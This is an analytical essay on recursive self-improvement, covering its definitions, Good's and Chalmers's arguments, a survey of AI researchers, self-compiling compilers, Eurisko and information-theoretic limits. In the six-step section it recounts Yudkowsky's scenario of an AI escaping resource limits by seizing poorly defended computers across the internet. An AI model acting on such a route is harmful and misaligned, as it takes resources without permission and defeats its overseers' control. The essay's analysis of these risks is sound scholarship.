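# Recursive Self-Improvement: Does Repeated Self-Revision Lead to a Qualitatively Stronger AI?

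## Recursive self-improvement: the idea and its several meanings

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable version of itself, or a more capable successor, and the new system then does the same. Many forecasts of catastrophe from AI rest on the informal argument that each round makes the system better at carrying out the next, so enough rounds will produce a system qualitatively stronger than the first. Researchers disagree about whether this follows, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things.

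I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the first well-known statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, the machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In this three-sentence passage, he did not estimate how big each gain would be or how long it would take. Much of the rest of the paper concerns the brain, because Good thought designers would have to understand human thought better before they could build the first such machine.

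Good's machine starts out beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a lower starting point. By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about a "seed AI", an initial program that people would build and that would then do the rest of the development itself. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and expected recursive self-improvement to appear only once the system already had considerable general intelligence. Nobody is sure who coined the phrase. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with making it popular, and think it plausible that it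 began there. In the 2008 version the AI rewrites its own source code, including the parts it uses for writing code. An anonymous archive of failed predictions, Boys Who Cried AI, records Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that seed AI would go "critical" around 2008 or 2010.

For some years, only a small circle used the phrase. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky over how sudden such a process would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange and takes its title from a comic-book noise for a very fast rise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "recursive self-improvement" in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2026 the term reached investors and the general press. The Information reported that OpenAI had sponsored a conference on the subject in San Francisco and that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million.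 Der Spiegel (2026) explained RSI to German readers as AI that would learn to learn better. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares the terms used in sixty years of writing on the topic and shows that most had only one user, while RSI is among the few that caught on.

### What an AI system consists of

Yudkowsky pictured a program reading and rewriting its own code. Present-day systems are not well suited to this, and understanding why helps clarify what "self" refers to.

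A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is mostly an enormous list of numbers, called weights. Its architecture determines how the weights combine to turn input text into output text. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. Starting from arbitrary values, it gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast amount of text.

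Further training follows, much of it on problems with answers that a machine can check. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the method, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of text that led to correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but other kinds of work need people to build the exercises. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer invertedpassion (2026), gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout. A data company hires someone who does such deals for a living to set up a mock office with documents and spreadsheets and write down what would count as success. AI companies buy thousands of these practice environments.

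A finished model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions while its weights stay fixed. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call this a harness, and treat an AI agent as a model plus a harness operating in an environment. Training and running a model both require chips, and the amount of computation those chips make available is called compute. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to its co-founder Tom Brown in a video for investors transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

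AI can have a hand in changing any of these parts:

| Part | What it is | How an AI system can help change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model computes with | The model's own successful attempts become material for its next round of training |
| Training data | Text, exercises and practice environments | A model writes new exercises |
| Training method | The goal of training and the rule for adjusting weights | A model grades answers in place of a human marker |
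| Architecture | The plan by which the weights combine | A program searches through alternative designs |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory and instructions | An agent rewrites its own instructions or tools |
| Chips | The machines that do the arithmetic | AI tools help engineers to design new chips |

For most of the field's history, machines adjusted only the weights, while people settled nearly everything else. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, trace how researchers have since let machines change more parts, so that models now produce some of their own training data and score some of their own answers. They regard AI that redesigns its own architecture and code as still in its infancy, and they call full RSI, in which every part can change, a "theoretical vision". The evaluator, which decides which proposed changes to keep, also belongs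 with these parts, although it may be outside the machine. It can be a test, a proof, another model or a person. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) likewise treats how an agent chooses among modifications as a separate part that can change, and rejects the idea that self-improvement is a single thing.

A model does not ordinarily change its weights while it is working, and neither the model nor its makers can read them as a programmer reads code. But it can edit its scaffold, which is plain text and software, or help to build another model. The LessWrong forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes between building a better AI and redesigning oneself. In "easy RSI", AI systems take over research from humans and develop other, better AI systems. In "hard RSI", a system re-engineers itself, keeping its memories and goals but gaining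 a more efficient design. Yudkowsky's early texts describe something close to hard RSI. Nearly everything that AI companies report as RSI is the easy kind, in which the "self" that improves is a line of successive models.

### Three definitions in use

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" has in mind some feedback in which more capable models help people, or models, build better ones. They disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted a number of prominent users of the term by how much feedback they require.

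The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) counts any feedback from AI systems into AI development. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this definition to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong. Willison also uses it, describing RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". So does Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who told *TIME* that RSI "in the broadest sense, is not a future phenomenon"; Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeats the remark. In this sense, RSI is already here, since programmers at AI companies use models every day to build models. Cunningham and colleagues object that the definition is too broad, because almost every technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

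A second group uses the term only when the feedback is strong enough to speed up progress. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback that causes super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a milder version, "prosaic" RSI, which is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found the term too muddled to use, so they call the case that interests them self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

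The strictest definition requires full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Clark, reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Richard Socher, the founder of Recursive Superintelligence, wants the whole process of generating, carrying out and checking research ideas to be automatic, according to *RSI is the new AGI* (2026). Clark calls this version "maximalist". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his estimate of a better than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The same article also uses RSI in its loosest sense, for AI merely "contributing to" faster AI research.

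This explains how Hubinger could call RSI a present phenomenon while two colleagues wrote "We are not there yet". They agree about what Claude can do but mean different things by "RSI". This ambiguity does harm in arguments. Evidence that AI writes most of a company's code supports the claim that RSI has begun in the loose sense. Someone who then takes that claim in the strict sense, and connects it with Good's intelligence explosion, is concluding far more than the evidence supports.

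Full automation and acceleration are also distinct. If AI systems did all AI research but each discovery was much harder to make than the one before, progress could slow down with no human involved. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good's "unquestionably". Progress could also speed up while people still chose every research question, as long as AI did the remaining work faster each year and the choosing did not become the bottleneck. Even if AI were able to automate research, regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that a machine could do at the same cost.

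The loose sense of "recursive self-improvement" is uninformative, but it is useful here because it refers to a loop without specifying whether the loop speeds up or whether people are still part of it. Each stricter sense settles one of those questions by definition.

### Whose self?

The definitions above assume that there is a self to improve, and Salvaggio asks what that self is. On this account, a loop can make progress only if something supplies a signal of what counts as better and something revises that signal when it stops being useful. Current models can do this better for some layers of their own development than for others. AI agents working together are typically instances of the same trained model, so they bring little variety, and Salvaggio compares a sealed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Where one draws the system's boundary therefore affects what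 it appears able to do.

If the boundary encloses everything that goes into the next Claude, it includes the researchers who decide which problems are worth the compute, the outside experts who write practice environments, the data firms that employ those experts, and chips from four manufacturers. The "self" is then a company together with its suppliers. This fits Favaro and Clark's report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

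The objection weakens the phrase more than the worry behind it. A company whose product makes its own staff faster can also accelerate, and Good's reasoning never required the machine to work alone. But the wider boundary does change where we should expect delays. A better model does not by itself speed up chip deliveries or increase the number of buyout specialists willing to write exercises. Believers in full automation will reply that the human share of the work is shrinking as models take over more tasks. That may well be so, and it means observers can check Salvaggio's question by looking at which jobs inside the boundary still need a person and how much those jobs hold up the rest.

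### Four separate claims

People who say that an AI "improves itself" may be making any of four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false. Clark has compared recursive self-improvement to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself, and this example helps show how the four claims differ.

The weakest claim is that the system modifies itself, meaning that it changes its own code, weights, training or tools, whether or not the change helps. A printer that makes a new print head for itself has modified itself once the head is installed, even if the new head prints worse.

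Saying that the system gets better is a further claim. The new print head lays down thinner layers, and the toy figures have smoother faces. Knowing this requires comparing the figures or measuring them with an instrument, and a bad measurement will let bad heads through.

Getting better at improving is something else again. A printer might turn out exquisite figures and still be no better than before at making print heads, if heads depend on some property, such as resistance to heat, that thinner layers do nothing for. Its improver ability, how good it is at producing further improvements, would not have moved. Liu and colleagues put the distinction into a formula for one round of revision:

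Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing under revision, k numbers the rounds, Φ is the feedback on how X performed, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and picks the ones to apply. X can get better round after round while I stays unchanged. Liu and colleagues count a process as recursive self-improvement only when it revises I as well. This requirement is stricter than the loose definition and different from requiring full automation.

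The last claim is that the system becomes different in kind. If a printer becomes ten times as fast, ten of the old printers could still match it. But if its print head becomes fine enough to print a working electronic circuit, with wires thinner than the old head could lay down, no number of old printers could produce that circuit, however long they ran.

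## The argument and the steps it leaves unstated

People who expect recursive self-improvement to produce a qualitatively different machine usually argue for this in two or three sentences. They start with a system that can improve itself, end with one far beyond human ability, and cover all the rounds of revision in between with a single word or clause. The wording has changed since the 1960s, but writers nearly always use such a word or clause in place of an argument for the intermediate steps.

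### The wording, from Minsky to the AI companies

Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, notes that Good only implies that this process repeats. The reader has to infer that AI₁ builds AI₂, which builds AI₃.

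Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky wrote that once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", "a rapid evolutionary process will ...". He noted that programs of the day could already improve other programs, but only ones much simpler than themselves. His conclusion depends on what "genuine" means. If it means the ability to make one real improvement to oneself, a rapid process does not follow, because the program may find no further improvements. If it means the ability to keep improving, the conclusion follows, but only because that meaning already assumes it. Minsky did recognize that the program would need "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one", a requirement Good had passed over.

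Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls that self-improvement was a proposed topic for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and that attempts to build a self-improving system then failed for half a century. The idea of an AI that improves itself indefinitely became known as the "bootstrap fallacy". "Fallacy" is too strong a word, because the failures were of the particular programs people had tried and don't show a mistake in the reasoning.

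Yudkowsky developed the argument further in two blog posts of December 2008. In the first, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses X for its own memory, so it can install the new algorithm and bring a better memory to the next task. Yudkowsky wrote that human programmers have to push such a system along at first, but that it eventually makes "improvements large enough to cascade into other improvements", and Good's explosion follows. The memory example doesn't show that the improvements would be large enough, because it doesn't establish the size of any gain. Yudkowsky did offer other support for this step, from the evolution of brains and from a claim that such growth must either fizzle or explode.

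Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, placed the threshold at the point where the AI is "smart enough to do AI theory", meaning that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. But thousands of people are smart enough to do AI theory, and their progress has not exploded. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can use what it discovers to rewrite itself, whereas people cannot rewrite their own brains. This difference is real, but it leaves open how much theory remains to be found and how much each discovery would help the AI that made it. Yudkowsky also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of such a process, and made only "qualitative predictions".

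Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states the doubtful part of the argument as an explicit condition. Bostrom wrote that an early AI could design a better version of itself, which could then design a better one, and that under some conditions this might continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Nearly all of the dispute is about those conditions, which he tried to specify with a ratio of the effort put into improvement to the difficulty of achieving it.

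The AI companies' versions read more like plans. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a plan to build automated researchers that would further improve AI capabilities. As summarized, the plan assumes that further improvement is possible and worth the resources required. By 2026 OpenAI had published two pieces about RSI on the same day, and Willison noticed that one of them did not spell out the abbreviation.

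Anthropic was more explicit in June 2026. Its staff were handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and Favaro and Clark wrote that this trend, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", points to a system that builds its own successor. The first condition covers every question about whether the trend can go that far, and the second covers every question about inputs. Even if both are met, the claim reaches only a machine able to design the next machine, which is roughly where Good's claim begins.

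Favaro and Clark state the conditions openly. They call RSI "not inevitable", and the first of their three possible futures is a stall, in which exponential curves turn out to be S-curves that flatten. Progress could stall because more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity might run short. They consider a stall unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same curve without flattening. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential.

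### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

The most careful statement comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out with numbered premises so that an opponent would have to say which one to deny. He distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

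1. Within centuries, someone will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades too.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive, but like each premise, it holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers allowed plenty of time, since many believers expected the first step to take decades. He assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, and he did not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

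A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers deliberately did not define a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would have made the conclusion nearly empty. But he acknowledged that the boundary is unclear, since a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the system never had the capacity. This matters for the chip shortage that Favaro and Clark imagine. If the shortage is a defeater, the argument can still be sound even though no intelligence explosion occurs, but if it is a lack of capacity, one of the premises is false.

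Chalmers based his case for the first premise on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AI. Some philosophers reply that such a system would lack real understanding. Chalmers set that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

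The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can readily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because people can't readily improve it to have more intelligent children. If people build AI by programming or training, they can keep adjusting the program or the training, and Chalmers expected those adjustments to produce AI above the human level.

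The third premise covers the largest increase in intelligence, from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supported it by mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by showing that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its maker, and δ the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Chalmers claimed that for every n, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If the steps never end and each adds at least δ, intelligence must eventually pass any level, including AI++.

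Chalmers used a "proportionality thesis" to argue that every step should be that high. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought denying it was perhaps "the most promising way to resist" the whole argument. The journal that published his paper later printed 26 commentaries, and in his reply Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis. Thorstad (2022) has since challenged the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom does enough to defend it.

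### Endless improvement with a finite total

Without the proportionality thesis, Good's reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to. As Chalmers sets it out at the start of his paper, a machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Even if every step is true, the argument shows only that each machine is better than the one before, not how much better.

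Suppose the best human designer scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a machine that scores 110. That machine builds one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each gain after that is half of the last. Every machine improves on its maker, for ever. Yet no machine in the series reaches 120, because each gain covers exactly half of the distance that remains. In symbols, the gains add up to

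10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

Chalmers's induction fails here at the first opportunity. His δ is 10, and the second gain is only 5.

Shrinking gains do not always mean a ceiling, though. If the gains are instead 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any finite level.

| Round | Gain, halving each time | Total so far | Gain of 10 divided by the round number | Total so far |
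|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 3.33 | 18.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 2.5 | 20.83 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 1 | 29.29 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 20 | 0.1 | 51.87 |

The unbounded series is hardly an explosion. It needs more than twelve thousand rounds to total 100, ten times its first gain.

A ceiling may also be very high. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, and the first gain is g, the total gain is g/(1 − r). With a first gain of 10, the total is 20 if r is 0.5, 100 if r is 0.9, and 1,000 if r is 0.99. In the last case, machines that started at a score of 100 would approach 1,100. Believers can therefore accept that gains shrink and that physics sets a limit, as both Chalmers and Yudkowsky do, and still expect machines far beyond any person. A sceptic has to show that the first gain is small enough, and that later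 gains shrink fast enough, to keep machines from far surpassing people.

Halving can also support the believer's case if it applies to the time each round takes. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. By 2008 Yudkowsky found the question behind this argument, of what happens when computers do the research, "horrifyingly naive". But the argument shows why the size of the gains and the length of the rounds need separate treatment, since halving the gains puts a ceiling on the machines, while halving the waiting times would bring an explosion if the gains held up.

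### What AI researchers believe

Field and colleagues put the question to AI researchers in August and September 2025. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts that growth would be explosive. At least eleven people must therefore have held both the concern and the doubts. These views are consistent, because a process can be dangerous without being explosive. Many of them feared that automated research would amplify every other risk, or that institutions would fail to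 keep up.

Their reasons included limits on compute, which came up in eleven interviews, and limits on data, which came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since a model can produce ideas in bulk.

The sample does not show what AI researchers in general believe. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and people who take the subject seriously may have been more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. One author devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the team used Claude to assign some of the positions. The interviews are also dated. Participants described systems that could manage software tasks of an hour or two, but by early 2026 Anthropic was reporting twelve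 hours.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This split is harder to interpret because both groups have pressures that could affect what they say. The company researchers cited what they had seen firsthand, including past objections that had turned out to be wrong, but some sceptics replied that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. Among academics, one participant said that raising the subject at a university risks being taken for a crackpot. The number of people on each side is therefore weak evidence, and the specific constraints they named are more useful.

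### The argument in six steps

Thorstad, following earlier writers, divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. This division suits a dispute about growth curves, but it includes little detail about what has to happen within a single round of self-improvement, where several of the interviewed researchers saw problems. A finer division has six steps.

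1. **The system can alter what fixes its performance.** The AI in Yudkowsky's example can replace the algorithm it remembers with. A program that can change only the colours of its display also modifies itself, but nothing it does well or badly depends on them.

2. **The changes it keeps are improvements.** A new memory algorithm might store things faster and recall them less reliably, and something has to decide whether that counts as better. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that a model must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before it can improve without people. Hanson raised a related difficulty in *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010). Minds, he argued, resemble cities, whose parts depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a designer who starts afresh has to be very sure "which changes are actually good ideas".

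3. **The changes make it a better improver.** Better recall might help an AI to answer questions about history and do nothing for its ability to design memory algorithms. Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers this step, and it covers the next one too, because it asserts both that intelligence helps with design and that the help keeps pace.

4. **Later gains do not shrink too fast.** This is the content of Yudkowsky's "large enough to cascade", and the halving series shows what happens without it. The words "too fast" have to stay, since gains that shrink slowly can still carry a system a long way.

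5. **Rounds are short enough and inputs do not run out.** A series of excellent improvements that took a century each would not alarm anyone now alive. Anthropic's "given enough compute" belongs here. *Hard Takeoff* considers an AI that would need fifty years to carry out the changes it already has in mind, and has it escape by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. That supplies the missing input by assuming that the computers are there to take and that nobody takes them back.

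6. **The sum is a difference in kind.** A gain in speed alone would not be enough. Chalmers builds this step into a definition: AI++ lies as far above the best human as the best human lies above a mouse. We think of people and mice as different in kind, but the definition measures only a distance, and someone still has to show that going far enough along the scale brings new abilities with it.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 correspond to the four claims that the 3D printer illustrated. Steps 4 and 5 are about repetition, so they are easy to miss in an argument that describes one round and then adds "and so on". They also need a different kind of evidence. One experiment on one system can show that it altered its own code, or that the altered version scores higher. Showing that gains hold up requires a trend over many rounds, and the rounds that matter most have not happened yet.

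The argument's six steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can make it look weaker than it is. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true, multiplying would give about a 53 per cent chance that all six hold. But a system that was very good at AI research would probably also be better at judging its own changes, and might find ways to get more out of the chips it had. Whether a step holds can also change from one generation of systems to the next, so a sceptic who shows that a step fails for today's models has not shown that it will fail for later ones.

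Yudkowsky also objected to this sort of accounting. In his debate with Hanson, he described his case as a disjunction, meaning that he had several separate reasons to expect a sudden rise in capability and not all of them needed to be true. Self-improvement was the most important, but the others included a sudden windfall of computing power and the possibility that general intelligence has a threshold that a system could cross after a few last changes. If he is right, a machine different in kind could arrive even if one of the six steps fails. But it would have arrived by another route. A system that suddenly gets a thousand times as many chips, for example, may gain new abilities without having improved itself.

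## Self-modification: what a system can gain by rewriting itself

The first step of the argument, that a system can change what determines its performance, is the easiest to establish. Self-modifying software has existed for decades, and two old examples show that a system may gain little by rewriting itself.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into the machine code that a processor runs. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code faster without changing what the program does. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can write it in the language it translates and have it compile itself. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why repeating this would not give a better compiler each time.

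Suppose the first copy of the compiler is slow because an older, poorer compiler translated it. When this copy compiles its own source code, it produces a faster copy. The new copy follows the same source code, so it translates every program, including itself, in the same way as the first. When it compiles its source again, it produces an identical copy, with no further speed-up.

The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that a full build makes the compiler three times. The compiler already on the machine builds a first copy, the first builds a second, and the second builds a third. The second and third copies should match, because the compilers that built them have the same source code. A contributor to the help-list thread *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories (without bootstrap)* pointed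 out that the third build is useless to anyone who skips the comparison. When the copies differ, the developers look for a mistake. In *Bootstrap comparison failure*, an entry in the project's bug tracker, Jonathan Wakely (2012) listed ten files that differed.

Yudkowsky noted an exception. A compiler might have more possible optimisations than it has time to search, and a faster copy would get through more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and each gain brings a further gain one-fifth as large, the total speed-up goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never passes 25. This limit is g/(1 − r) again, with g at 20 and r at 0.2. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the ratio k, a symbol taken from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Both a chain reaction and a chain of improvements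 die out if k is below one.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could change far more of itself than a compiler can. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which proposed new heuristics and could apply to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, Eurisko went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics that would usually still work after being changed. Eurisko designed computer circuits. It also designed fleets for Traveller, a space war game, and became champion without having played a person before.

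Eurisko then ran out of improvements because its new heuristics led to too few further ones, even though Lenat weeded out the bad ones. Yudkowsky concluded that access to its own rules is not enough for a system to keep improving. Eurisko made its changes blindly or by simple procedures, and it had an enormous number of possible heuristics to search. It lacked what Yudkowsky calls "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities. On this account, we can infer little from Eurisko's failure about a system that starts with human-level intelligence and can also edit itself.

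According to a participant in a 1998 thread on the Extropians mailing list, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Lenat decided that researchers had already found most of the big gains and that progress now depended on "lots and lots of small knowledge chunks". He then built Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge. If he was right, self-editing would help little, because the missing knowledge has to come from outside the system. Another participant replied that Cyc had failed at all its major goals.

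One program cannot settle this, and the evidence from Eurisko is weak. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reported that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results in some thirty years, and raised the possibility that Eurisko was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. Since Lenat pruned the heuristics by hand, it is hard to know how much the program contributed to the Traveller victory.

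### Fixed programs can do the same

An ordinary program can compute anything that a self-rewriting program can. For example, suppose a program doubles every number it receives and, after the hundredth, replaces its own instruction "multiply by two" with "multiply by three". A program that never changes can give the same answers by counting the numbers, multiplying the first hundred by two, and multiplying the rest by three.

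The same method works for every self-modifying program. An interpreter is a fixed program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. If a self-modifying program runs inside an interpreter, its rewrites change only the contents of the interpreter's memory. The interpreter stays the same and, given the same inputs, produces the same outputs. Ordinary computers work this way, since a processor follows fixed rules even when software rewrites itself.

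A contributor to *A model of RSI*, a 2008 thread on the SL4 mailing list, concluded that a program's rewriting itself "is only an illusion". This goes too far. A program with fixed code can give the same answers as one that rewrites itself, but it may take much longer, and a self-edit that cuts a calculation from a century to a minute is worth having. Still, a program doesn't need access to its source code to improve, because it can also improve through what it stores in memory. Locking an AI's code would therefore not by itself prevent self-improvement.

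### What a closed system can add to itself

Some people have argued that information theory rules out self-improvement. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* answers one version of this argument, which began on Twitter and uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

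Now suppose a program p₀ runs with no input from outside and no source of randomness. It writes a successor p₁, which writes p₂, and so on. Anyone can describe the nth successor completely by giving p₀ and the instruction "run this and stop at successor number n". Its complexity therefore cannot exceed that of p₀ by more than the length of that instruction:

K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(n) + c

Here c is a constant for the part of the instruction that stays the same, and K(n) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a logarithmic bound of this kind from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. The number one million takes about 20 bits to write, or about 40 in a simple code that also marks where the number ends. So a million rounds of self-improvement can add only about as much complexity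 as a few letters of text.

A program that cannot write anything more complex than itself could not write a more intelligent successor if greater intelligence required greater complexity. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it does not, since random noise has the highest complexity and no intelligence. He imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner of their competition. The winner might be very intricate, but its complexity is no greater than that of the program that specified the competition. According to the LessWrong post, bad reasoners can even be more complex than good ones, because a full description of a bad reasoner has to include its particular mistakes.

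Under the bound, an AI cannot learn the result of a coin flip in another room by building a cleverer successor. Nor can a closed system work out, for every program much larger than itself, whether that program will eventually stop. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks it lies far above anything humanity could reach, because even a 400-bit program might simulate a universe full of advanced civilisations given enough time and memory.

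Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so arguments based on it don't rule out most of what people mean by self-improvement. A reader of the LessWrong post gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have nearly the same complexity, since their source code differs only in the number of games to play, but only the second can play well immediately. The rules of Go already determine which moves are best, but searching for them would take impractically long. Training lets the program find good moves quickly.

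*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what such a system gains. Standard measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the game's rules and the training method both have short descriptions. The paper's alternative, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, but a higher value does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

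A calculation by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, makes the same point with a search. A row of n boxes holds one prize, which is equally likely to be in any of them. After opening b boxes, a searcher has on average learned this many bits about where the prize is:

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

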